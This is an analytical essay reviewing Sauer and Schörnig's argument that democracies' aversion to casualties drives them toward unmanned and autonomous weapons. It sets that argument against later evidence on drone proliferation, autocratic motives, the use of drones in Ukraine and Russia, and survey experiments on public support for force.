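# Sauer and Schörnig's thesis that democracies' aversion to casualties drives unmanned and autonomous weapons

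## The argument of the 2012 paper

Unmanned weapons are armed vehicles or aircraft with no person aboard. A remote operator usually steers them, as with the American Predator and Reaper drones flown over Afghanistan and Pakistan. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Every military has some use for machines that take over dirty, dull or dangerous work, but democracies adopted them early. By one count, 24 of the 34 states with larger drones in 2011 were democracies. In *Killer drones*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) set out to explain why. They argued that democracies want to spend little on arms, lose few of their own soldiers and stay within the laws of war, and that unmanned weapons seem to serve all three aims at once. But they also argued that, in the long run, relying on these weapons may defeat each aim and make democracies more willing to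 attack non-democracies.

When the paper appeared in the journal *Security Dialogue*, Frank Sauer was a lecturer in political science at the Bundeswehr University in Munich and Niklas Schörnig was a senior research fellow at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF). Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group founded in 2009 to press for limits on armed robots, and they thank participants in one of its workshops for suggestions. So they had a policy in view from the start, which doesn't count against their argument but may help explain why they give more space to the drawbacks of drones than to their attractions.

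Schörnig had made much of this argument two years earlier in *Robot Warriors* (Schörnig 2010). He counted more than 45 states that owned or were developing drones, and thought drones especially tempting for Western states because they replace soldiers on the battlefield and Western publics were growing uneasy about the deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. He also worried about a lower threshold for using force and about who is responsible when a machine kills, and he called for arms control. The 2012 paper adds a theory of why democracies as such should behave this way.

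### Cautious citizens

The theory starts from a passage in Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant reasoned that if citizens must consent to a war, they will be "very cautious", since they will have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets or hunts and may go to war as if to a "pleasure party". (The passage is in the essay's First Definitive Article; the 2012 paper places it in the first preliminary one.) Kant was writing about republics, by which he meant representative governments with separated powers, and he considered direct democracy a kind of despotism. Modern writers apply his reasoning to representative democracies.

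Kant's essay inspired much of democratic peace theory, the research on why democracies have rarely or never fought one another. Geis and Wagner (2011), in *How far is it from Königsberg to Kandahar?*, sort the explanations into two families. In the institutional explanations, leaders who need votes avoid wars whose burdens fall on voters. In the normative ones, politicians who settle disputes at home by negotiation do the same with governments they recognise as similar. Neither family easily explains the wars that democracies do fight against non-democracies, which researchers long attributed to remaining undemocratic elements within the democracies. The German political scientist Ernst-Otto Czempiel, for example, attributed the Vietnam war to a lack of democratic control.

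Harald Müller took a different approach in *The Antinomy of Democratic Peace* (2004). He uses "antinomy" to mean a premise from which both a conclusion and its opposite follow. For example, democracies' concern for human rights gives them a reason to leave a fellow democracy alone, and also a reason to bomb a dictator who is massacring his subjects. Sauer and Schörnig read Kant's sentence about cautious citizens similarly. Czempiel had taken it to mean that citizens with a real say would practically always refuse to go to war. On Sauer and Schörnig's reading, cautious citizens weigh the pros and cons, so their decision depends on the burdens war would impose on them. Much of the paper depends on this reading. With drones, citizens still decide the way Kant described, but the burdens they weigh change.

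### What democracies want

The case that democracies are thrifty about defence is the least secure, and Sauer and Schörnig treat it cautiously. They cite statistical studies in which more democratic states spend less on their militaries in peacetime. The explanation is that leaders win re-election with public goods other than weapons, and that parliaments and the press punish waste. American defence budgets are an obvious problem for this claim. Sauer and Schörnig answer that they need not prove the pattern. They assume it for the sake of argument, because they are disputing the inference that low military spending makes states peaceful.

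Sauer and Schörnig give the most weight to casualty aversion, the unwillingness of a public or its leaders to accept deaths among their own soldiers. They give two reasons to expect it in democracies. The first is self-interest, since elected leaders fear losses more than dictators do because rising deaths reduce support for the mission. Research on this effect goes back to the political scientist John Mueller's work on Korea and Vietnam. His 1973 book, as summarised by the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2005), argued that support for a war declines as casualties mount. The second reason is moral. Liberal democracies rest on the idea that each individual has rights nobody may take away, including physical integrity, so they should value a soldier's life for its own sake.

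The two reasons for avoiding casualties can lead to different decisions. A leader who fears only the polls can hire fighters whose deaths the public does not count, but a leader who values each life gains nothing by this, because the hired fighters' lives matter too.

Summaries of the thesis tend to omit that casualty aversion depends on the kind of war. Sauer and Schörnig expect any democratic population to tolerate heavy losses in a war of necessity, fought for self-defence or survival. Tolerance is lower in a war of choice, which the state could decline, such as a humanitarian intervention. Deaths that seem unnecessary or in vain turn people against a war. In *Why do Western States Love (Military) Robots?*, a lecture he gave after the paper came out, Schörnig added that aversion rises when the main parties disagree about the mission, when the soldiers are conscripts and when nobody can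 see progress.

This limit comes partly from a rival view of public opinion. In *Success Matters*, Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver used the Iraq war to argue that Americans will accept significant numbers of combat deaths under the right conditions. Their tolerance depends on whether they believe the war is right and whether they think it is likely to succeed, and Reifler and colleagues found that expected success matters more. In 2005 Mystery Pollster listed Mueller among the scholars who criticized this thesis or took a different line. If the thesis is right, a government in trouble can pull its soldiers out of danger or persuade people that it is winning. Drones should then appeal most where such persuasion fails, and Sauer and Schörnig do place them in conflicts where no one can say what victory would look like.

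On law, Sauer and Schörnig list the duties to distinguish civilians from soldiers, to keep violence proportionate and to hold someone accountable for what was done. They cite research that democracies comply with the laws of war better than other states once they have ratified the treaties. But they concede that democratic restraint holds only while victory and the safety of one's own troops look assured. Democracies also tend to answer grave violations in kind, and they rank their own soldiers above foreign civilians.

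The sociologist Martin Shaw had called that ranking "risk transfer", his term for fighting in ways that move danger from one's own soldiers to others. *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004) gives his figures for the resulting deaths. In the Kosovo war of 1999, the enemy killed no NATO soldiers, while about 1,000 enemy soldiers died and Western forces killed about 500 civilians. He estimates that the Iraq war of 2003 killed 140 Western soldiers, 9,200 enemy soldiers and between 3,750 and 9,900 civilians. Shaw grants that Western forces did not aim at civilians and killed far fewer of them than in Vietnam or Korea, but he argues that planners know small massacres will happen and accept the risk. He also argues that because the sight of death on television had been the main political danger of war since Vietnam, a war in which few Westerners die is less politically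 dangerous for Western leaders.

Shaw was describing crewed bombers, cruise missiles, artillery and local allies. War had come to carry little political risk before armed drones were common. Finding out what drones add therefore requires a comparison with Kosovo, where NATO had already reduced its combat deaths to zero. *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, a later book, raises a different difficulty for Shaw, who treats aversion to sacrifice as fixed, although the ranking of lives can shift even within one deployment. This is less of a problem for Sauer and Schörnig, who let aversion vary with the kind of war and its progress.

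### The casualty trap and the silver bullet

Schörnig had coined the phrase "casualty trap" in 2009, in an article on the German army in Afghanistan. In this trap, a government sends troops on a mission whose goals keep shifting. Soldiers die, nothing seems to improve, and public opinion may suddenly turn against the mission. The government then halts operations to prevent further deaths, and the mission can no longer succeed.

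Democratic governments have tried to limit casualties among their own troops by hiring private military companies, which attract less scrutiny than regular forces, and by bombing from the air while local forces fight on the ground. Sauer and Schörnig judge that both approaches had produced mixed results. The preferred solution was to replace soldiers with machines, or labour with capital. A liberal state needs a weapon that is precise and uses little force, and would like it to be cheap. A cruise missile with a large warhead keeps the state's own soldiers safe but may kill everyone near the target, which conflicts with the wish to fight lawfully.

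A drone seems to meet all of these requirements. It needs no life-support system, its pilots cost less to train and pay, and its simpler airframe supposedly needs less maintenance. Its crew is far from the fighting. It can circle for hours over a possible target, move closer in case of doubt and then fire a guided missile. In Kosovo, NATO pilots stayed above a minimum height to avoid Serbian anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate and put people on the ground at greater risk. A commander can order a drone to fly lower without risking a pilot, so in principle the conflict between protecting one's own forces and sparing civilians disappears. Sauer and Schörnig call the drone a "silver bullet" because of this combination of advantages, but they qualify nearly every part of the claim with "seemingly".

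Sauer and Schörnig find it plausible that rich states, most of which happen to be democracies, buy the latest technology simply because they can. But they consider this explanation incomplete, because even the American budget is limited and forces choices. The US Army, for example, gave up its advanced Comanche helicopter in favour of slower, cruder drones. In *Liberal Preferences as an Explanation for Technology Choices* (2014), Schörnig later argued for combining this explanation with casualty aversion instead of treating the two as rivals, with technology as the push and the wish for a war with few deaths as the pull.

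### The boomerang

The second half of the paper goes back over the same wants and predicts that drones will frustrate each of them.

Sauer and Schörnig question whether drones save democracies money. Much of a drone, from the airframe to the control software, comes from civilian industry, so others can obtain it and copy what works without paying for the pioneer's failures. China based its first few drones on existing designs and by 2010 could display around 25 models at arms shows, some of them armed. NATO states, in a hurry to protect their troops, fielded immature equipment and lost much of it to malfunctions. Each unrecovered wreck, such as the American drone that came down in Iran in 2011, may give away its technology. Democracies therefore have to keep spending to stay ahead. Even without that spending, the savings were uncertain, since a single Predator or Reaper needed as many as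 170 people to launch, command, recover and repair it and to process its images. Sauer and Schörnig give no matching figure for a crewed aircraft, so this reveals a hidden cost but doesn't show that drones are more expensive, and they say the question is still open.

On casualties, Sauer and Schörnig suggest that an enemy who cannot reach the pilot will look for someone he can reach. They quote the legal scholar Paul Kahn, who argues that the imbalance of power in the West's favor itself creates the conditions for terrorism. If the victims are civilians at home, the state has protected its soldiers but not the people whose lives democracies value even more. Drone strikes may also rally a population behind the extremists, as critics of the campaign on the Afghan-Pakistani border feared. All this is reasonable conjecture, but it has not been measured. Estimates of civilian deaths from that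 campaign differed greatly at the time, and nobody can derive a rate of retaliation from them.

The prediction about the threshold for the use of force, meaning how much must be at stake before a government decides to fight, follows more closely from the premises. If fear of casualties holds leaders back from wars of choice, a weapon that removes the fear also removes that restraint. This can happen without bad faith. Sauer and Schörnig say that states owe their soldiers the best protection available, but leaders who provide it will back missions they would have refused if the risk to soldiers had been greater. The paper cites the Obama administration's argument that the Libya campaign of 2011 needed no authorisation from Congress, partly because it put no American troops at risk. If other states build up drones too, Sauer and Schörnig expect regional and global arms races, which would raise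 the danger of war and eventually lead to more deaths.

Sauer and Schörnig concede in a footnote that force without risk to one's own side might make it easier to rescue people from mass atrocities. Someone who thinks democracies stood by too often in the past could therefore accept the whole mechanism and welcome it. Later publications differ on whether the mechanism operates at all. The editorial summary of Koch and Schörnig's *Autonome Drohnen*, a German article of 2017, presents the lower threshold for using force as already a reality, while according to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), the effect of unmanned weapons on leaders' readiness to use force "remains unclear".

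Remotely piloted aircraft already raise legal doubts. Kahn holds that a soldier's right to kill depends on mutual risk. A sniper in a war zone may get caught, but a pilot on another continent runs no such danger. Kahn would therefore treat force used without such risk as a kind of policing, under much stricter rules than war. There are also practical questions, such as whether an off-duty drone pilot driving home in ordinary clothes is a lawful target.

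Weapons that choose their own targets raise harder problems. Telling a civilian from a fighter is difficult in irregular war, where even the definition of a civilian is disputed. Proportionality requires a judgement about how much harm to bystanders a military gain can justify, and critics doubted that anyone could put this into code. The roboticist Ronald Arkin disagreed. He argued that a robot with an "ethical governor" might behave better than soldiers in some situations, because it feels neither stress nor fatigue and has no life of its own to protect. He asks critics to compare it with the actual record of human soldiers instead of an ideal. Sauer and Schörnig leave this dispute open, though they doubted that any robot then imaginable could acquire the tacit knowledge such judgements require. That opinion was about the machines of 2012 and is now dated. The problem of responsibility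 is less dated. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a machine acts in ways neither its designer nor its commander could foresee, it is unjust to punish either of them and meaningless to punish the machine. A more capable machine would not solve this problem, and could make it worse if its choices were harder to foresee.

### From unmanned to autonomous

The argument has a gap between unmanned and autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted aircraft already keeps its pilot safe, so letting it choose its own targets saves no additional pilot. Casualty aversion can therefore explain why a democracy would adopt unmanned aircraft, but it does not obviously explain why anyone would remove humans from targeting decisions.

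Sauer and Schörnig recognise that they need another factor here, and they add speed. They observe that drone operators are turning from pilots into supervisors who divide their attention among several aircraft. As combat becomes more automated, decisions come faster, until waiting for a human is an "unacceptable military disadvantage". Each side's automation then forces the other to automate further, or in their phrase, "autonomy begets autonomy". Some autonomous weapons that existed in 2012 fit this pattern. The American Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, works by itself because a sailor would react too slowly.

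This second mechanism applies equally to autocracies, which have the same reason to hand over decisions when they face a fast opponent. The two mechanisms also operate in different kinds of war. Casualty aversion is strong in wars of choice, which are typically fought against weaker enemies, and there Sauer and Schörnig themselves praise the drone for its ability to wait hours for the best moment to strike. Insurgents with rifles and roadside bombs create little pressure to decide in milliseconds. An opponent with automated weapons does create that pressure, but a war against such an opponent is more likely to be one of necessity, in which Sauer and Schörnig expect a democratic public to tolerate heavy losses.

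The wish to save money might fill the gap. If one drone ties up 170 people, a defence ministry has good reason to automate their jobs, and PRIF noted in its announcement of the 2010 report that growing autonomy makes human controllers superfluous. The wish to fight lawfully might also fill it, for those whom Arkin convinces. In his later lecture Schörnig claimed that "more automation" had extra advantages for both costs and the safety of one's own troops, but he did not explain how the troops would benefit. They might benefit where an enemy can jam the radio link, because the alternative to an autonomous aircraft may then be a crewed one, in which case casualty aversion does favour autonomy. The 2012 paper does not rely on this argument, and anyone who made it would have to show how often the situation arises.

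The 2012 paper is better read as making two arguments. The first is that casualty aversion, along with thrift and concern for law, helps to fill democratic arsenals with unmanned weapons. The second is that competition over speed then pushes these weapons towards autonomy, as it would in any arsenal. The popular summary, that democracies' fear of casualties drives them towards autonomous weapons, merges the two. E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox*, for instance, files Sauer and Schörnig under "democratic risk-aversion" and treats technology as a separate school of explanation. That label fits the argument about unmanned weapons but omits the main mechanism in the argument about autonomous ones. Proof that voters cannot bear casualties would therefore support the first argument but add little to the second.

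### An open outcome

In discussing speed, Sauer and Schörnig write that the incentive to field autonomous weapons "will be overwhelming" and that their arrival is "only a matter of time". Yet they conclude that "nothing is overdetermined". These statements are compatible if the incentive is one each state faces alone, since states sometimes agree through arms control to give up what each would otherwise build. Sauer and Schörnig also count free speech and open deliberation among the distinctive features of democracies. Even if decision-makers look only at the short-term benefits, non-governmental organisations and civil society can force a sober public debate about unmanned weapons, with arms control among the options. They do not call for condemning drones outright, because drones can protect people, may turn out cheaper in some respects and do not in themselves violate international law.

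Schörnig sounded less hopeful in the lecture. He said that politicians benefit now and will be out of office or dead when the problems arrive. Even Germany, which usually supports arms control, wanted the machines, and he did not see how inspectors could verify a capability that consists of software. He called disarmament "virtually impossible" and suggested a code of conduct on use instead.

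## Which states acquire unmanned weapons, and why

Sauer and Schörnig found that 24 of the 34 states with larger drones were democracies. They took the list of states from the International Institute for Strategic Studies and classed a state as democratic if it scored 6 or higher on Polity IV, an index that runs from −10 for a full autocracy to +10 for a full democracy.

Of the 34 states that owned a larger drone, 24, or 71 percent, were democracies. That figure is less impressive when compared with the share of democracies among all states, which the paper does not do. Marshall and Cole (2011), whose research centre compiles Polity, used the same threshold in *Global Report 2011* and counted 95 democracies among 164 countries, or 58 percent. Freedom House, which defines democracy differently, put the share for that year at 60 percent in *Freedom in the World*. So 34 states picked at random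 would include about 20 democracies on average, and 24 or more about one time in fourteen. About 25 percent of democracies owned a larger drone, against 14 percent of other states, a modest gap that may well be real.

Wealth could produce the same gap. Large drones require money, engineers and a working electronics industry, and most rich states are democracies. If seven in ten of the states that could afford a large drone were democratic, the count would be 24 even if aversion to casualties played no role.

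Sauer and Schörnig answer the objection that armies simply buy the best technology available with the example of the Comanche, a fast, stealthy helicopter that the US Army gave up for cruder drones in 2004. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain why the Army preferred drones. The Army could have made the same choice to save money or because it doubted the helicopter itself. An autocracy facing the same costs might also have cancelled the programme.

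### Who bought armed drones

Statistical studies can separate the effect of regime type from the effects of wealth and outside threats. For *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data on the spread of drones. They found that states facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and that technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated ones, which supports the wealth explanation. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. The 2012 paper would lead one to expect a different pattern, because if casualty aversion rose with democracy and drove acquisition by itself, mixed regimes should fall between democracies and autocracies. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that democracies and autocracies each have their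 own incentives.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which states pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They found that regime type had no significant effect up to 2010, but that non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both from 2011 to 2019. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

Horowitz and colleagues attribute the change to China's entry into the export market. Their Majalla essay, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of those 18 bought them from China, and nine of the 11 were non-democratic at the time. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in that period.

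American policy contributed to this. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, discourages exports of craft that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres. Its drafters had missiles in mind, but the rule also covered large drones, and from 2011 to 2019 the United States exported armed drones only to France. China is not a formal member and says its export models fall just under the limit. It also attaches fewer conditions to their use.

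A change in supply cannot by itself refute a claim about demand. An autocracy that bought a Chinese drone in 2014 may have wanted one just as much in 2005, and a democracy that bought none may have been waiting for US permission. The eightfold gap therefore reflects both how much states wanted armed drones and how easily they could get them. Sauer and Schörnig's count has the same problem, because it also measures ownership rather than demand.

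The result for 1994–2010 is more awkward for them. These are the years in which democracies supposedly led the way, before China changed the market, and yet regime type had no significant effect. A defender could reply that only three states obtained armed drones in that period, too few for a statistical test to detect much, and that the 2012 paper counted larger drones of every kind. That is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the claim of a democratic lead resting on three owners of armed drones and a surplus of about four democracies in the wider count. (Three states picked at random would all be democracies about one time in five.)

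In his 2014 chapter combining casualty aversion with technological competition, Schörnig made the narrower claim that casualty aversion explains why drones first became popular and why Western democracies promoted them from the start. Chinese exports do not contradict this claim, because it is about the pioneers. But there were very few pioneers, so it is also harder to test.

Testing the broader claim about demand would require a period in which democracies and autocracies could buy on similar terms. Such a period may have begun in July 2020, when the Trump administration reinterpreted the 1987 rules to make slower drones such as the Reaper easier to export. Turkey was increasing its sales around the same time. Horowitz and colleagues' data end just before this, and drones have since spread much further. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos report in Lawfare that 40 states used drones by 2023, up from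 16 in 2018. They also report that drone attacks had been launched by 91 non-state groups, few of which answer to voters.

Begüm Büyüksavaş's master's thesis at Sabancı University, *An Analysis on Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2021), tried to measure demand for armed drones by the number traded. It reports partial support for a link with the level of democracy and no significant differences among types of authoritarian regime. The figures come from a United Nations register to which governments report voluntarily, and buyers' and sellers' entries often disagree. The register also omits drones that states build for themselves. The thesis therefore provides only weak support for the democratic explanation.

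### What autocracies gain

Autocrats have their own reason to replace soldiers with machines, since soldiers may refuse orders. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, point out that repression has often failed because large numbers of troops would not fire on fellow citizens. A ruler with drones needs to persuade fewer people to fire, and can put those people in one place where his most loyal supporters can watch them.

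Unlike casualty aversion, this motive leads directly to autonomous weapons, because a government that distrusts its drone operators has a reason to remove them from the decision to fire. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, predicted in 2015 that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weak link. This was a forecast about his country's rivals. Turkey and Nigeria have used armed drones against insurgents at home, but that is different from using them against a crowd that soldiers refuse to shoot.

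Precision weapons, which were supposed to attract democracies because they spare civilians, can also serve autocracies. Bales and Mutschler (2025), in *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, argue that autocracies use them to hit civilians deliberately. An autocrat who controls the media and restricts political participation faces few political consequences at home for this. Their main case is the air war of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in Yemen. In a shorter essay, *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, they cite more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022, over a third of them on civilian sites such as farms, markets and water plants. For another 39 percent of the raids, nobody could identify the target. Guided weapons made it affordable to bomb a single well or fishing boat, which would have been wasteful with unguided bombs.

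When the same two air forces flew in the American-led coalition over Syria, they kept more closely to military targets. Bales and Mutschler infer that a democratic leader restrained them. That may be right, but the enemy and the stakes also differed. Gaza is harder to explain this way, because Israel is a democracy and has killed very large numbers of civilians with precise weapons. In the essay, they suggest that weakening courts and democratic norms in Israel may help explain this. This is plausible, but the theory becomes difficult to disprove if every brutal democracy counts as an eroding one. Their evidence also covers guided weapons in general, so it doesn't establish that autocracies buy drones for this purpose. It does mean that we can infer little about how a government intends to use precise drones from the fact that it likes them.

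### Motives inside democracies

Researchers can't learn what officials were thinking from statistics on ownership, so some have studied decisions within particular democracies. The fullest account is *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald trace how the United States came to own its unmanned weapons, which include mines, torpedoes and missiles as well as drones.

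According to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, their explanation rests on two beliefs held within the American defence establishment. One group, associated with Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment at the Pentagon, thought that technology moves in revolutions and that whoever masters the next one wins. It wanted weapons that shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it. Another group believed that the public would not tolerate casualties and that the military must keep its people out of danger. The two groups competed for money. Missiles did well in this competition after the Gulf War of 1991, and drones did well during the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001. The identities of the armed services also mattered. The Air Force, run largely by fighter pilots, adopted drones partly because it felt insecure about its standing as an independent service.

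The book supports Sauer and Schörnig in one important respect. It says that "the U.S. public is casualty intolerant" (quoted in Studies in Intelligence, 2026) and that unmanned technologies relieve the resulting constraint on decision-makers. Officials who believe the public is intolerant will buy drones even if, as Reifler and colleagues argued, Americans will accept deaths in a war they expect to win. But the book also shows a strong competing motive, faith in military revolutions, which is not specific to democracies.

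Both reviewers doubt parts of the book's causal account. Wes Hutto, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds it unclear whether the champions shaped events or merely succeeded when a war happened to suit their favourite weapon. Robert Coventry, in Studies in Intelligence, objects that the book almost ignores the CIA, which pioneered the Predator. A study of one country can show that casualty aversion influenced its purchases, but it cannot establish the democratic thesis, because it cannot show that autocracies lack some equivalent.

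Isaac Bennett thought the United States was a poor test because its budget is so large, it fights so often and it influences other democracies. His doctoral thesis, *Changing the Calculus of War* (2024), therefore compares Australia, the United Kingdom and Israel. He used official documents and surveys to weigh casualty aversion against economic gain and strategic advantage as reasons for developing remote and autonomous weapons. He found support for casualty aversion as a motive in Britain and Israel, but strategic advantage was the likelier motive in Australia. A later Australian Army Research Centre paper on the lessons of Ukraine fits this finding, since it recommends faster innovation to keep a "competitive edge" against near-peer opponents. The Australian result is the most interesting of the three because documents and surveys record the reasons officials are willing to give, and saving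 soldiers' lives is an easy reason to give. It suggests that a democracy can want these weapons without casualty aversion being the main reason.

### Machines in place of soldiers

A rival explanation is that armies replace soldiers with machines to save money, whether or not the country is a democracy or has any special concern for its soldiers. As a country grows richer, wages rise, and recruiting and training a soldier costs more relative to a machine. Erik Gartzke raised the issue in a 2001 article on whether regime type affects how states anticipate casualties. If wages drive the choice, rich autocracies should buy machines as eagerly as rich democracies. The Saudi and Emirati reliance on air power in Yemen is at least consistent with that.

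Jonathan Caverley also starts from capital and labour, but he considers voters as well. *Democratic Militarism* (2014) questions Kant's assumption that citizens who consent to a war also bear its burdens. Caverley looks at the median voter, the person in the middle whose vote decides an election. Suppose a drone campaign costs the state 100 dollars per head, but the median voter pays only 40 in tax because the rich pay more, and neither she nor her family will have to fight. She will support the campaign if it is worth 50 dollars to her, although it costs the country twice that per head. *The Political Economy of Democratic Militarism*, a related paper, finds support for this cost-shifting in opinion data from several democracies.

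Caverley, like Sauer and Schörnig, expects democracies to favour machines and to fight more readily once they have them, but for a different reason. In his account, the voter likes an expensive military because someone else pays for it, so economic inequality should increase demand. Casualty aversion gives no reason to expect that. Caverley's logic also implies a difference between regimes. One contributor to an ISSF roundtable on Caverley's book expects autocracies to prefer strategies that use many soldiers, because the rich hold power there and can push both taxes and military service onto the poor. Russia fits that expectation better than the Gulf monarchies do.

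### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine helps distinguish between explanations that usually lead to the same prediction. It has been buying ground robots by the tens of thousands, although Sauer and Schörnig's 2012 account implies that its demand for machines that replace soldiers should be fairly weak. Ukraine is fighting for survival, and they expect a democratic public to tolerate heavy losses in such a war of necessity. It is also much poorer than the states that pioneered drones, and it postponed the elections due in 2024 under martial law, which weakens the link between casualties and votes.

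According to SLDinfo's *Lessons from the Drone Wars* (2026), the robots carry supplies to trenches, evacuate the wounded, do engineering work and sometimes fire weapons. These jobs have to be done in zones where small attack drones are likely to kill anyone moving in the open.

Ukraine could have at least two motives for using robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Its commanders may be short of soldiers, in which case even a commander who cared nothing for his men would send a robot, because he could not replace the men he lost. Or they may want to keep their soldiers alive regardless of how many they have. Evacuating the wounded by robot can serve either motive, since it saves lives but also spares the stretcher party and may return the rescued soldier to duty. One way to tell the motives apart is to count the people each machine needs. A commander who is short of soldiers gains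 nothing from a robot that takes three people to run and replaces two porters, though one who wants to save lives may still use it. The American Predator needed up to 170 people, so it did little to relieve a shortage of personnel, which suggests that the United States bought it for other reasons. A Ukrainian robot that needs only one or two operators would serve both motives, so one cannot tell from its use which matters more.

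Radio jamming is a reason to make unmanned machines autonomous, because software can finish the job after the enemy has cut the link. A long optical fibre trailing behind the machine also solves the problem, without autonomy. For a supply robot, jamming connects casualty aversion with autonomy, because someone may have to carry the ammunition on foot if the robot stops halfway. The connection is much weaker for a small attack drone, because the operator can launch another if jamming brings one down. Autonomy then mainly raises the number of hits, which any army facing a capable jammer has reason to want, whatever its form of government.

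Some Ukrainian drones do not replace soldiers. In Operation Spider Web, Ukraine used swarms of cheap drones to destroy far more valuable aircraft at distant Russian airbases. The drones were attractive because they provided reach at a low price, which may be why Ukraine's arsenal looks so different from the American one. Coventry quotes Schneider and Macdonald, who ask why the United States, with its remotely piloted aircraft, was so "ill-prepared" to support a war of small drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. A few hundred expensive aircraft can be enough for a state that wants to spare its pilots in a war of choice, but a state trying to stop an invasion needs cheap weapons in huge numbers.

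Russia has also turned to unmanned weapons, despite a very different attitude to losses. Its government chose to start the war, and it has kept sending infantry forward although Ukrainian drones inflict a high proportion of its casualties. Meanwhile, it has quickly expanded its own drone force. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Authoritarian Learning* reports that output of the Garpiya, a one-way attack drone, rose from 2,000 in 2024 to 6,000 in 2025, and that the drones use Chinese engines that the exporter had labelled as refrigeration units. Such a drone serves the same purpose as a missile and costs less, so a government has reason to buy it whether or not it values soldiers' lives.

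So a government can build a large unmanned force without being averse to casualties. Casualty aversion may still affect which jobs the machines do. If it does, the two armies should differ less in how many drones they launch than in how often they still send people on foot over ground that a robot could cross.

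## Survey experiments on public support for force without casualties

One step in Sauer and Schörnig's prediction about the threshold for force is that voters become more willing to support an attack when it puts none of their own soldiers in danger. Researchers can test this step with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of a story about a planned attack. Because the assignment is random, if one group supports the attack more than another, the likely reason is the wording.

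Ordinary polls can't separate people's reasons in this way. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, list thirteen American polls from 2012 and 2013 in which between 53 and 83 percent supported drone strikes on suspected terrorists. Supporters may have liked the pilots' safety, the accuracy of the missiles or the idea of killing terrorists.

### Drones, pilots and paratroopers

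In Walsh and Schulzke's main experiment, everyone read a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen, from which terrorists had recently tried to bomb an American airliner. One group then read that the United States planned to attack the bases with drones, so that "no American military personnel would be placed at risk". A second group read that ordinary aircraft would bomb the bases, and that the militants probably had no weapons that could hit the aircraft. A third read that paratroopers would attack, with no mention of risk. Everyone rated the plan from 1 to 7. The respondents were 1,000 adults whom the polling firm YouGov had matched to the US population, and 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, whose users tend to be younger and more liberal than the population as a whole.

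Respondents in both samples supported using drones slightly more than using paratroopers. After adjusting for age, party and similar traits, Walsh and Schulzke found that the odds of a top rating in the YouGov sample were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. Without the adjustment, the difference was statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards.

Respondents expected far more American casualties with paratroopers than with drones, but about the same chance of success and the same harm to civilians. This suggests that they preferred drones because they feared for the soldiers. The drone story arguably told its readers what to think about the risk, but another experiment left that reassurance out. Its 1,000 YouGov respondents played the secretary of defense, choosing between pairs of attacks, and they also preferred drones to ground troops. A high risk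 to civilians or a good chance of success affected their choices more than the weapon did.

After Kosovo, the more important comparison is between drones and crewed aircraft. In both experiments, Americans supported drone strikes and strikes by crewed aircraft about equally, which is a problem for the thesis. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that after decades of American superiority in the air, people assume the pilots will come home. In a June 2014 poll, however, 56 percent favoured drone strikes against the Islamic State, while 43 percent favoured strikes by manned aircraft. The public might prefer drones more clearly in a war against an enemy who can shoot aircraft down, but slow drones like the Reaper do badly in such wars.

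Walsh and Schulzke then varied the purpose of the attack as well as the weapon, which gave them twelve stories, each read by roughly 300 people from Mechanical Turk. The aim was to kill terrorists who were planning to bomb airliners, to stop Yemen from firing on oil tankers, to save a friendly government from rebels, or to stop Yemen's army from committing atrocities against minorities. Replacing drones with ground troops cut the likelihood that someone would agree with the attack by 15 to 20 percentage points when the aim was to protect the tankers, the friendly government or the minorities, and by about half as much when it was to kill terrorists. Walsh and Schulzke write "percent", but they calculated these figures by subtracting one predicted probability from another.

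This pattern supports Sauer and Schörnig's thesis more than the small average effect does. It fits their distinction between wars of choice and wars of necessity, since only the terrorists directly threatened Americans. Respondents were more willing to send troops against the terrorists than to send drones for any other aim, so the purpose mattered more than the weapon. In the same experiment, drones got more support than crewed aircraft when the aim was to protect the tankers or the friendly government, but not when it was to stop atrocities or terrorists.

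Walsh and Schulzke cite Sauer and Schörnig, and judge that predictions of drones undermining democratic accountability are "probably too strong". They note that roughly 20 to 40 percent of respondents opposed even the drone attacks, which gives politicians a reason to keep looking for peaceful solutions. But a government doesn't need everyone's support. An extra 15 to 20 percentage points could turn a minority into a majority, and opinion may well be closely divided over a war of choice. Their stronger argument is that public opinion is only one influence on the decision to fight. More than 70 percent of Americans backed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so President Bush did not need drones to win support, and a leader who is determined to fight may do so without a majority.

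The respondents also judged an attack in which nobody had died yet, so the short scenario about Yemen cannot reproduce Schörnig's casualty trap, which takes effect only later in a war. Even if drones make little difference to support at the start of a war, they could make a large difference to how long the public tolerates it.

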